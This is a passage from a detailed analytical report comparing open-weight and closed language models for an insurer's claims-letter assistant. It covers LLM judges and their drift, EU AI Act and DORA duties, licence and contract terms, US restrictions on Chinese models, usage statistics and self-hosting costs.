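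Small open models are much riskier as judges. *aipsy-judge* (2026) tested seven open-weight models as judges, using a rubric for psychological safety, and six failed. Three of the six often couldn't produce a verdict in the required format. The other three followed the format but gave nearly everything a high score and caught at most 2% of the safety failures.

The correction formula is unreliable for a judge that fails good and bad letters about equally often. It divides by TPR minus FPR, which is close to zero for such a judge, so a small error in either rate produces a large error in the result.

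Open weights have a clearer advantage in repeatability, because closed judges can change their verdicts even at temperature zero. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini changed 2.8% of its verdicts when asked again, and GPT-4.1-mini changed 7.9%. An insurer that hosts its own judge can avoid this by running it in a deterministic mode.

Repeatable verdicts can still be biased. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that models graded essays consistently, but that each was too harsh or too lenient in its own way. Averaging ten verdicts from the same judge doesn't remove this bias.

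An insurer that self-hosts its assistant so that no provider sees its claims would lose that confidentiality if it sent them to a closed judge. It could run an open judge itself instead, or give the closed judge only invented or anonymised claims, provided they resemble the real ones.

### Keeping the measurements comparable

The basic remedy is for the insurer to keep a fixed set of old drafts and handlers' labels for them. If the judge's verdicts on those drafts shift, the judge has changed, not the assistant.

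Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested this with simulated streams of chatbot answers, replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge with the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through. With a fixed set of 200 labelled items, and one rescored for every five ordinary answers, the method detected the new judge in all 60 runs. With 50 items and one rescored for every 20 answers, it detected the change in only four. In another test, Li made the judge much harsher, and with the smaller set the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs.

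Pass-or-fail verdicts need an even larger set. Suppose an update changes the judge's verdict from pass to fail on 4% of good drafts and from fail to pass on 1%, which raises FPR by three points. The insurer would need about $8 \times 0.05/0.03^2 \approx 440$ good drafts to detect this reliably, by the formula for repeated tests on the same claims. Labelling them at five minutes each would take a handler about a week.

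Stored transcripts reduce the number of drafts handlers have to read. The insurer saves every draft with the claim file, the rubric, and the judge's version and verdict. After an update, the new judge regrades 500 old drafts, and handlers read only those whose verdict has changed. In the earlier example, about 456 of the 500 drafts are good. If the new judge fails an extra 3% of those and changes nothing else, handlers have about 14 drafts to read. This works even if the provider retired the old judge without notice. The insurer can also regrade drafts from earlier months to put the whole history on the new judge's scale.

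Running a pinned open-weight judge beside the closed one gives an earlier warning. If both judges start to fail more letters, the letters have probably got worse. If only the closed judge does, an update to it is the more likely cause, though the closed judge may instead have detected a fault that the open one can't. Someone should read a few of the disputed letters before deciding.

A fixed set of drafts becomes less representative as new policies and kinds of claim appear. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a production system in which people label a fresh sample of about 300 items each week, chosen to include many new ones. The judge has to agree with the majority of raters nearly as well as an individual rater does. If it falls too far behind, the team revises the rubric, has a person approve the new version and keeps the old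 one in case it needs to revert. The insurer could manage with a smaller sample, but it should remeasure TPR and FPR whenever it changes the production model, because the judge may find a new model's mistakes easier or harder to spot.

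## Responsibility, contracts and public rules

When an assistant's letter misinforms a claimant, a court will probably hold the insurer responsible. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling didn't depend on which model the chatbot ran on, so an insurer that hosts Kimi and one that calls Claude probably have the same liability to a claimant. They differ in their obligations to regulators and in whether they can recover any of the loss from someone else.

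### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act, a provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Running the servers that answer requests does not by itself make a company a provider. A deployer uses an AI system professionally and under its own authority. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) equates providers with developers and deployers with users as a shorthand, but a company can be both a provider and a deployer.

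The insurer is probably both the provider and the deployer of its claims assistant under the EU AI Act. Building the assistant and putting it into service for its own staff is enough to make it the provider. Anthropic or Moonshot is the provider of the model it runs on. These roles are the same whether the model is open-weight or closed. An insurer based in London comes under the Act if it uses the assistant's output in the EU, for example in letters to policyholders in Ireland.

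The insurer's duties depend mainly on what it uses the assistant for. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes judging whether a person is creditworthy and pricing life and health insurance, but not drafting letters about burst pipes. Under the Act, the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and show before release that the system meets the requirements. A deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep the logs for at least six months.

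These high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation called the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed them. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that credit assessment is among the postponed uses.

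| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new prohibitions, and the marking of AI-generated content by systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring |
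| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The marking duty could already affect the insurer. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the duty applies to providers, as defined in the AI Act, of systems that generate text as well as images and sound. The Act exempts tools that only assist with ordinary editing, but it's unclear whether an assistant that drafts whole letters qualifies. The developer of a closed model may build a mark into the text, while an insurer that hosts its own model might have to add one itself.

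### What the open-source exemption covers

The Act exempts some developers of open models from writing certain technical documentation and from supplying information to companies that build on their models, according to *Unlocking the Weights*, an August 2026 alert from the law firm Cooley. These developers still need a policy for respecting EU copyright law and must publish a summary of their training data.

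To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and the licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines rule out licences that exclude commercial use or limit the number of users. Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter Qwen model could qualify because it has a standard open source licence, but the largest version has commercial restrictions and probably couldn't. The exemption also doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. The largest open-weight models may well exceed that threshold.

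The exemption applies to the model's developer, and it can leave the insurer worse off. If the insurer built a tool for pricing health cover on an exempt model, it would still have to document the tool for regulators, but the model's developer would have no duty to prepare the information the insurer needs. The developer of a closed model has to supply such information to companies that build on the model.

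### When fine-tuning creates a new provider

A company that modifies a general-purpose model can become the AI Act provider of the modified version. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold for the computing power used in the modification at a third of that used to train the original. If the company can't find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of $10^{23}$ operations, or a third of $10^{25}$ if the original has systemic risk.

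The insurer would stay far below the line. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. Suppose the insurer fine-tunes the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on its 5,000 old claims, at 2,000 tokens each, and goes through them three times. That is 30 million tokens, so the work takes about

$$6 \times (27 \times 10^{9}) \times (3 \times 10^{7}) \approx 5 \times 10^{18}$$

operations. Even the lowest threshold, $3.3 \times 10^{22}$, is nearly 7,000 times higher. To reach it, the insurer would need about 200 billion tokens of training text. A company that did cross the line would have to document only its own changes, such as the new training data.

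A change of use is much more likely to add duties. If the insurer bought a finished letter-writing tool from a start-up and began using it to assess applicants for health insurance, it would become the provider of a high-risk system under the AI Act, even if it had trained nothing. This is true whether the tool is built on an open-weight or a closed model.

### What the contract covers

The insurer has a contract with the provider if it uses a closed model, but downloaded weights come with a licence, which mostly sets out what the insurer may do and promises little in return. Cooley warns that companies that host their own models may have no indemnity (a supplier's promise to pay if a third party sues over the product).

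| | Closed service | Hosted open-weight endpoint | Self-hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright claim over an output | Business terms often include an indemnity, with exceptions | Depends on the host | The insurer normally pays |
| Uptime | Often no guarantee on standard terms, but large customers can negotiate one | Depends on the host | The insurer's own responsibility |
| Claims data | The provider's terms on storage and use | The host's terms on storage and use | No model provider receives it |
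| Limits on use | The provider's usage policy and terms | The host's terms and the model's licence | The model's licence |

A copyright indemnity is worth more to a company that generates software or advertisements than to one that writes claims letters. It might help if a letter reproduced a rival's copyrighted policy guide, but such indemnities usually exclude text that the customer supplied or altered, and handlers alter most drafts. The insurer is more likely to lose money because a letter states the wrong sum. If the assistant misreads the excess on 2,000 claims and each mistake costs £100, the insurer loses £200,000. Standard terms typically disclaim accuracy and limit the provider's liability to about a year's fees, so an insurer that pays £40,000 a year could recover at most £40,000 and would probably recover nothing. Self-hosting therefore gives up very little protection against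 this kind of error.

Open-weight licences can contain unexpected terms. Cooley lists limits on commercial use and volume, branding requirements, and occasional "copyleft" terms, which require a company to release its modified version under the same licence. The 2025 licence for Kimi K2, for example, required any commercial product or service with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. Many insurers earn that much each month.

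Developers have trouble enforcing these conditions against people who hide. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's Llama models although the licence prohibited it. An insurer is easier to find and sue, so it should assume that the licence binds it in practice.

Using a host is a middle option. According to Cooley, hosts may offer support, contractual protections and established security controls, though customers have to manage them like any other supplier. An insurer that wants open weights and someone to hold responsible for the service can pay a host for both, but it should check whether the host's promises cover the model's answers or only the servers.

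Large customers sometimes try to pass their own duties down the supply chain. In June 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the American government, proposed contract terms for AI that would do this. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports NVIDIA's objection that the terms would exclude open models, because a developer that publishes weights may never see government data and can't comply. Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, called it irrational to hold the platform responsible for models it doesn't control. Both companies have an interest in lighter terms, but they have identified a real gap. A developer that only publishes weights has signed no contract with the people who use them, so someone closer to the customer has to accept the risk.

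### Training on a closed model's answers

Closed providers' terms also restrict Provos's plans for synthetic data and for training an open-weight replacement on saved answers. Anthropic prohibits customers from using Claude to build competing models, and other large developers have similar clauses. In 2025, OpenAI's business terms made an exception for models that only classify or organise data, as long as the customer didn't distribute them.

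It's debatable whether the insurer's letter-writing model would "compete" with Claude. The insurer wouldn't sell the model, but would use it to stop paying for Claude. The risk varies with the kind of synthetic data. Hostile invoices and invented test claims are probably safe, because the insurer uses them to test its model and never trains on them. Using Claude's letters as training examples is closer to what the terms prohibit, and training a full replacement on a year of saved answers is closer still. The insurer should get written permission or train on its handlers' approved letters instead.

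An open-weight teacher can avoid the problem only if its licence lets users train competing models on its outputs. Cooley notes that some open-weight licences restrict this. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which has no such restriction.

If the insurer ignored the terms, the developer would probably have to sue for breach of contract. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) considers contract a stronger basis for a claim than copyright or trade secrets in most cases. The paper also points out that terms of service don't bind people who never agreed to them, but the insurer did agree.

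An insurer might also lose its account before anyone went to court. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes measures that Anthropic announced in October against bulk copying of Claude's abilities. Anthropic looks for suspicious patterns of requests, then cuts quotas, bans accounts and charges for some malicious requests even if they return nothing useful. It says its false-positive rate is below 0.1% but admits that the measures may disrupt legitimate users. An insurer that asks for thousands of model letters in one night could be mistaken for a copier, which is another reason to keep such work in a separate account.

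### What a bank has to show its supervisor

Banks, which might use a language model to read loan applications and recommend decisions, face some of the most developed rules on relying on models and suppliers. In 2011, American regulators published guidance on model risk known as SR 11-7. They asked banks to check whether a model's design was sound, monitor it in use, and compare its predictions with what happened. People independent of the developers had to be able to challenge the model.

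Under SR 11-7, a bank that could not see inside a model it bought was to rely more on testing, for example by changing the inputs to see how the results responded, or by comparing the results with another model's. The bank also needed a plan in case it lost the vendor's support. In April 2026, regulators replaced SR 11-7 with more flexible guidance that does not cover generative AI. Banks will probably keep using the older method for language models, because they still have to manage the risk and have no other standard to follow. Separate guidance from 2023 holds banks responsible for work they give to suppliers. American lenders must also give specific reasons when they refuse credit.

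Open weights help with only some of this. To judge whether a model's design is sound, the bank would want to know what the developer trained it on, and most developers of open-weight models don't publish that. The weights are more useful for monitoring, because the bank can keep the exact version it tested and compare this year's results with last year's. But if the bank fine-tunes a model, it becomes the developer of part of it, and its staff have to document and defend those changes.

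In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and most insurers since January 2025. They must keep a register of all their contracts for digital services. If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must set precise service levels and give the firm and its supervisors rights to inspect and audit the supplier. The firm must also have a tested plan for leaving the supplier.

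A bank is unlikely to get all of this from standard click-through API terms. It would have to negotiate, or buy the model through a cloud company with a contract designed for banks. Audit rights let the bank examine how the supplier runs and secures the service, but the bank can't use them to make the supplier explain why the model recommended refusing a loan.

Model weights that the bank downloads once for free are probably not a digital service under DORA, so its contract rules wouldn't apply to them. The rules would apply to a company that hosts the model for the bank or rents it cloud servers. If the bank runs everything in its own building, it avoids negotiating those contracts but has to meet DORA's requirements for backups, testing and incident reports with its own staff.

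DORA requires a bank to be able to leave a supplier without serious disruption, but not to own its critical components. This is close to the weaker version of Provos's first premise, that a deployer should be able to replace anything in the request path. A closed model with a tested substitute can meet that standard. DORA also gives banks a reason to adopt his division, because a closed model that only writes test cases probably doesn't support a critical function. The bank would still have to list the contract in its register, but the strictest terms wouldn't apply. They may apply to a closed judge that every release must pass.

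### The open letter and Anthropic's reply

In July 2026, AI companies argued in public about whether governments should restrict open weights. NVIDIA and 24 other organisations, including Microsoft, published an open letter on 24 July, and more than 270 had signed by 3 August. The letter opposes prohibiting open weights and argues that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". It acknowledges that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace.

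The warning is reasonable, as Anthropic's customers found in June. With open weights, no single provider can cut off every user at once, but companies that use the same model could still share a fault. If a hundred insurers ran the same Kimi model and it misread a common policy clause, they would all send wrong letters, and each would have to fix the problem separately.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied a few days later that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But because nobody can withdraw weights after release, he wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt. He also doubts that wide access necessarily favours defenders, because in biology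 an attacker might be able to turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years.

Both sides are describing the fact that nobody can recall released weights. This is a danger if the model turns out to help terrorists, but it is also what an insurer wants when it pins a model. Testing before release is sensible because a developer can keep the weights private only until then. But a model released in one country is available in all of them, and Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks China might cooperate on the risk of biological weapons, but that seems a lot to rely on.

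Each side also has money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* explains that NVIDIA benefits from every model that needs its chips, while Anthropic earns revenue from models that only it controls. NVIDIA has also invested about $800 million in Reflection, another signatory, according to Zhou. Mishcon de Reya notes that a rich laboratory can absorb the cost of mandatory testing more easily than a small open-source team, although it considers Amodei's exemption for less capable models "the right structure". Commercial interest doesn't explain everything, because Google and OpenAI signed the letter even though they sell mostly closed models. Both also publish some open-weight models.

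The American government has so far taken the opposite approach to Amodei's proposal. White House officials said in August that the government's voluntary security reviews would cover only closed models, though this could change. Tech Policy Press' *US governments AI risk review should apply to open weight models* argues for including open models. It accepts that such reviews need a ban on dangerous models that fail, and acknowledges the common view that nobody could enforce such a ban.

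### American restrictions on Chinese models

The American debate is mostly about Chinese models, because they include most of the leading open-weight ones. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation, which used Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding-tool company Anysphere as examples. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House*, reports that the chairmen made 12 recommendations, including these:

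- build an American open-weight alternative
- set a standard for recording where models come from
- create an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product
- bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure
- evaluate Chinese models systematically

In the foreword published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairmen compare these models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American phone companies bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a phone network depends on its supplier for updates and repairs, while a model on the insurer's own server needs no connection to its developer. The insurer could also replace the model in weeks or months if it had kept its test cases. But the chairmen are right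 that models are harder to trace, because companies can modify them, rename them and build them into other products without disclosing their origin.

The warning drawn from South Korea is less relevant to deployers. An attacker broke into several large banks there in September and October and, according to public reports, used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Barring the banks from running such a model wouldn't have stopped the attacker.

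The chairmen's point about dependence is stronger. They note that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) had reported similar signals from both governments. Either government could therefore cut off a deployer that relies on a steady supply of Chinese models.

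As of mid-October, according to Zhou, the United States had no general ban on commercial use of Chinese open-weight models, and the House recommendations published since then are not law. Two proposals in Congress were narrower than a general ban:

- The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using or buying Chinese models, or software built on them.
- Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would prohibit the Pentagon from using models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and other Chinese companies. It would also cover "derivative models", which developers make by fine-tuning, compressing or merging the originals or by training on their outputs.

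Neither would directly affect an insurer with no government business. But a start-up that sells drafting software to both insurers and federal agencies might drop its Chinese model for all its customers, because maintaining two versions costs more.

Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai's GLM models, is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, so American companies need a licence to export controlled goods and technology to it. The listing doesn't by itself prohibit using GLM, because downloading a model that Zhipu has already published sends nothing to Zhipu. Sending controlled technical data to its API could be a problem, and Cooley advises companies to check for such restrictions before deploying a model.

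A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). The rule doesn't restrict what an American or British insurer does with weights it has already downloaded. But it could slow the training of the next Chinese models, which the insurer might notice a year or two later.

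### How a ban on downloaded weights would work

Governments can act against both open-weight and closed models, but they have to direct their orders at different people. The June order on Fable 5 went to one company, which could switch the model off for everyone. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work for open weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Lawfare notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the June order and promoted it as a model that any company anywhere could download and run.

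A ban on GLM-5.2 would depend on its users complying. A government could order hosts to stop serving the model and websites to remove the file, but an insurer with its own copy could still run it, even though the law would require it to stop. The insurer would comply because its regulator can fine it or restrict its business, but criminals who had downloaded the same file would probably keep using it.

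The insurer would probably have more time than Anthropic's customers had in June, since a ban that thousands of companies must carry out needs a compliance period, like the Pentagon's 180 days for removing Anthropic's products. A legislature could also include exemptions. The FIREWALL Act would allow some for security research, and an insurer might ask for one to keep an old model for rerunning disputed claims.

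Enforcement would be difficult even among companies that wanted to comply. An inspector could identify an exact copy of GLM-5.2 by its hash, but fine-tuning or compressing the model changes the hash. Software the insurer bought might also contain a banned model under another name. The insurer could protect itself by requiring every supplier to disclose which model its product uses and what that model derives from, much as the proposed AI bill of materials would. It could also ask for notice before either changes.

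## Choosing for a particular task: costs, fallbacks and a worked example

Many companies now use both open-weight and closed models and choose between them task by task. They talk mostly about cost and less about control, whereas cost barely features in Provos's premises.

### What companies do now

Estimates of open-weight models' share of use in 2026 range from an eighth to more than three quarters, because they count different things. Much of the data comes from gateways such as Vercel's and OpenRouter. *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (Vercel, 2026) reports that open-weight models handled 11% of tokens on Vercel's gateway in April and 36% in July. In October, heise online (2026) reported that the share had passed 70%.

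Their share of spending is much smaller. In August, open-weight models handled 56% of Vercel's tokens but took only 14% of estimated spending, as Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, reports. The average closed token therefore cost about

$$\frac{0.86/0.44}{0.14/0.56} \approx 7.8$$

times as much as the average open one. Companies send harder work to closed models, so this isn't the saving they would get by moving everything.

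OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) shows the same pattern on a rival gateway. Growth looks slower at Databricks, a data company that hosts models for large organisations. Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026) reports that the open-weight share there levelled off after September, when OpenAI was cutting its prices.

| Source | What it counts | Open-weight figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | Tokens, late November 2026 | 78%, up from 31% a year earlier |
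| OpenRouter | Spending, 2026 | Just over a quarter |
| Le Monde Informatique, on Databricks | Tokens, early November 2026 | 30.9%, up from 7.3% in July |
| Mozilla | Developers who use open models, 2026 | 79%, against 71% for closed models |

The lowest figure is a share of customers, with about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers running an open-weight model in production in June, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). PwC's chief AI engineer also saw little use at scale, telling Kulp in August that clients were mostly experimenting. An economist at the expense platform Ramp called the growth in spending "marginal but meaningful".

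These accounts are compatible because a few heavy users can generate most of the tokens. On OpenRouter, the average request from an AI agent in October contained 86,200 tokens, about 24 times as many as a request from a person. A company that moves one busy agent to DeepSeek can therefore affect token share more than dozens of companies that keep their chatbots on Claude.

Most of the publishers also have an interest in the result. Vercel and OpenRouter make money by routing requests between models, and Databricks sells access to open-weight ones. Mozilla, which ran its survey with the research firm SlashData, campaigns for open source.

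The gateway figures don't show how many companies self-host. Vercel's open-weight share covers four Chinese developers that serve their own models, and Databricks counts only models on its own platform. Much of the growth is therefore on hosted endpoints, and Provos regards moving to those as swapping one vendor for another. In Mozilla's survey, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. More developers named infrastructure costs (27%) than poor performance (17%) as an obstacle.

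### AT&T, Tinder and two start-ups

AT&T, the American telecoms company, is the best-documented large case, though its executives give different figures. Mark Austin of its data office expected open models to handle 25% to 40% of its tokens this year, with a longer-term target of 65% to 70%, according to Fierce Network's *Open models are driving AT&T’s AI ‘tokenomics’ strategy*. In September, *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI* (Tan, 2026) reported that AT&T's chief data officer, Andy Markus, said the share had already risen from 20% in May to 40%. *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (凤凰网, 2026), which relays Financial Times reporting, also gives 40%, and a target of 70% within a year.

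Markus cited savings of up to 80%, while Austin said that costs had stayed roughly flat. Both can be true, because AT&T's use grew from 8 billion to 45 billion tokens a day. If the bill stayed flat, the cost per token fell by $1 - 8/45 \approx 82\%$.

AT&T looks first at products that have run on a closed model for more than a year, which account for about a quarter of its tokens. Austin estimates that open models are six to ten months behind closed ones, so they should now be able to do what a closed model could do when AT&T launched these products. This approach is sensible because a task that hasn't become harder doesn't need the best current model. AT&T also found seven uses, mostly sorting things into categories, that it could move to traditional machine learning.

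For other work, AT&T uses a router, software that picks a model for each request and sends the hard ones to a premium model. PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* (2026) reports that this cut costs by up to 56% on coding and some other tasks. Austin put the loss of quality at 2%, in a passage quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*.

Switching models in the middle of a long conversation can cost more than it saves. Providers cache text that a model has already processed and charge about a tenth of the usual price when the model processes it again. If a premium model costs $10 per million tokens, cached text costs $1 per million, while a $3 model would have to process the whole conversation at full price. This matters less for an insurer's letters, since each claim file is new.

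In January, the dating app Tinder expected to spend about $1 million on AI over the year. By July it was spending at a rate of $10 million a year, according to 凤凰网's account of the Financial Times report, and it has begun sending some ordinary users' requests to open-weight models.

Start-ups have moved faster to cheaper open-weight models. The gross margin of Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, fell from about 50% to minus 50% by June, according to *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026). At that margin, Harvey spent $1.50 to deliver every dollar of sales. The margin turned positive after Harvey built a model on Kimi K3. Lindy, which sells AI assistants, moved all its traffic to DeepSeek-V4 because it was ten times cheaper, its founder told WNYC (*American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*).

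These are mostly companies that were pleased with the change, and they say much more about their savings than about their error rates.

### A documented migration

Atomic Object's *How to Move an AI App from a Frontier Model* gives more detail about quality. In the summer of 2026, the developer of an internal prototype at the software consultancy tried to move it from closed frontier models to open-weight models on hosted endpoints. The prototype extracted information from documents, classified it and linked related items.

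The developer first built a test set from four months of the prototype's output, including routine, hard and ambiguous cases. He checked each case by hand and sometimes decided that the frontier model had been wrong. Without this step, a new model would have scored higher for copying the old one's mistakes.

He then compared GLM, DeepSeek and Kimi using the same documents, instructions, output format and settings. After that, he kept the model fixed and changed one instruction at a time. Fixing one fault often caused another. With one version of the instructions, the model found more useful information but also picked up routine scheduling and personal details. With another, it left those details out but missed useful information.

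In the end he changed the task by taking the linking of related items out of the main workflow, because it had created more review work than it was worth. In the final test, the open-weight model fully or partly reproduced 86.7% of the topics that people had accepted from the old system. Each extraction cost about three cents, 91.5% less than with the frontier model.

That match rate is hard to judge without knowing how many matches were only partial, and it doesn't count irrelevant topics the new model added. Some of the improvement in the product came from simplifying the task, which would have helped the frontier model too.

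The saving was small in dollars. The prototype cost $6.33 a day in early August, so a 91.5% cut to the whole bill would save about $2,100 a year, enough to pay for a few days of an engineer's time. The work made sense because the developer expected use to grow. An insurer should make the same calculation before it starts, and it already has the harder part of the method, its 500 old claims.

### When self-hosting pays

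Atomic Object avoided the cost of running its own machines. For a deployer that self-hosts, the monthly cost is

$$C_{\text{self}} = G\,r\,h + S$$

where $G$ is the number of graphics processors, $r$ the hourly price of each, $h$ the hours in the month and $S$ the cost of staff. An API costs

$$C_{\text{API}} = V p$$

where $V$ is the number of tokens and $p$ the price per token. Self-hosting costs the same however little the deployer uses it, while the API bill grows with use. The two are equal at the break-even volume:

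$$V^* = \frac{G\,r\,h + S}{p}$$

Suppose the insurer rents two eight-processor servers, one of them a spare, and runs both for all 730 hours of the month. Assume each processor costs $3 an hour and half the time of two engineers costs $15,000 a month in total. The total is $16 \times 3 \times 730 + 15{,}000 \approx \$50{,}000$ a month.

| API price per million tokens | Where the price comes from | Break-even volume per month |
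|---|---|---|
| $0.12 | Average for agents on OpenRouter, week of 9 November 2026 | 417 billion tokens |
| $0.41 | Average for people on OpenRouter, same week | 122 billion tokens |
| $10 | Assumed price of a closed frontier model reading new text | 5 billion tokens |

The OpenRouter averages cover both open and closed models. Agents cost less because they repeatedly process cached text, so the $0.41 figure is the better guide for letters.

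The insurer's usage is far below these volumes. Assuming each letter takes 15,000 tokens, 400 claims a day over 22 working days use 132 million tokens a month. Running the 500 test claims every night adds 225 million, so testing uses more tokens than production. The total of 357 million is about a fourteenth of the lowest break-even volume in the table.

The formula also ignores how much the server can handle. If $K$ is the number of tokens it can process per hour and $u$ is its utilisation, the share of that capacity in use, each token costs

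$$c = \frac{G\,r\,h + S}{u\,K\,h}$$

Halving utilisation doubles the cost per token. In this example, we assume the main server can process 72 million tokens an hour and the spare is idle.

| Utilisation | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|
| 100% | $0.95 |
| 50% | $1.90 |
| 30%, the most possible in a 50-hour week | $3.20 |
| 10% | $9.50 |
| 0.7%, the insurer's | $140 |

Even at full load, this server costs more per million tokens than the $0.41 that people paid on OpenRouter. To break even at that price, it would have to process 122 billion tokens a month, more than twice its capacity, and adding servers would raise costs as well as capacity. Against a frontier model priced at $10 per million tokens, the server would break even at just under 10% utilisation.

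Real throughput varies a lot with the model and the length of the text, and a server twice as fast would halve these costs. But hosting companies can fill their machines with requests from many customers at all hours, so a deployer with one daytime product will rarely match their price. In 2025, a manager at the cloud consultancy Caylent told VentureBeat that closed models had a lower total cost for most organisations, and that self-hosting suited companies with very high demand and simpler tasks. Since then, hosted open-weight endpoints have given other companies a cheap option that doesn't require servers of their own.

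Closed models can be cheap too. According to Le Monde Informatique, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 each passed 89.1% of Databricks' own coding tasks, at an average cost per task of $0.05 for Luna and $1.62 for Opus. An insurer that only wants a smaller bill should try a cheaper closed model before renting hardware.

### Fallbacks that fail together

Two services that are each down 0.5% of the time would both be down only 0.0025% of the time, or about 13 minutes a year, if their failures were independent. In general, the probability is

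$$P(\text{both down}) = P(A\text{ down}) \times P(B\text{ down, given that }A\text{ is down})$$

Suppose both services rent machines from the same cloud company, and that company's failures cause a fifth of the first service's downtime. Then both services are down together for at least $0.5\% \times 20\% = 0.1\%$ of the time, or nearly nine hours a year. That is 40 times the earlier figure, even though each service is as reliable as before.

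Two models from one provider usually share an address, a login system and an account, so one fault can stop both. An open-weight host may also rent from the same cloud company as a closed provider, so the insurer should ask each supplier where its service runs. A second model won't help if the insurer's own claims system is down.

A fallback can also respond promptly but write bad letters, which matters more the longer an outage lasts. Suppose the substitute makes mistakes in an extra 5% of drafts. In a 36-minute outage, handlers working ten-hour days would request about 24 drafts, and about one more than usual would contain a mistake. The suspension of Fable 5 covered 12 working days, or 4,800 drafts, so 240 more would contain mistakes. A rough substitute is therefore good enough for an afternoon, but one that may be needed for weeks needs the same tests as the main model.

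Many companies have tried a second provider without getting that far. Between July and 2 November, 72% of companies on Databricks' gateway used more than one provider, but a single trial request was enough to count. The insurer could run its 500 claims through the fallback every week and send it 2% of live claims, or eight a day. With live claims, the insurer would discover an expired password or a changed format before an emergency. It should also switch off the main model for an afternoon now and then, because eight claims a day won't show whether the fallback can handle all 400 daily claims.

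When Fable 5 returned in July, its daily volume on Vercel's gateway soon recovered, but nine in ten of the teams using it were new customers. Most would have been new anyway, because the model had been on sale for only three days before the suspension. Some earlier customers may also have been content with their fallback and stayed with it.

A working fallback is also useful when nothing has failed. Boris Renski, whose company Apelogic sells tools for open-source agents, argues that a company should run open models somewhere simply to negotiate better prices with closed providers (Fierce Network, *How should enterprises and telcos think about open weight AI?*).

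### Four designs for the claims assistant

The comparison below uses the volumes and prices above, with these further assumptions:

- One claim in ten is hard.
- Both kinds of model draft 97% of ordinary claims correctly. On hard claims, the closed model gets 85% right and the open one 70%.
- A closed judge reads another 225 million tokens a month to grade the nightly test.
- A handler costs $40 an hour and takes 20 minutes to repair a bad draft.
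- Maintaining a tested fallback takes $1,000 of staff time a month.

| Design | Monthly cost | Hard claims drafted correctly | If a provider cuts the insurer off | Extra staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed only | $5,800 | 85% | Minutes to switch to another of its models, but weeks to approve a new provider | None |
| Self-hosted open only | $50,000 | 70% | No model provider to lose | Half the time of two engineers |
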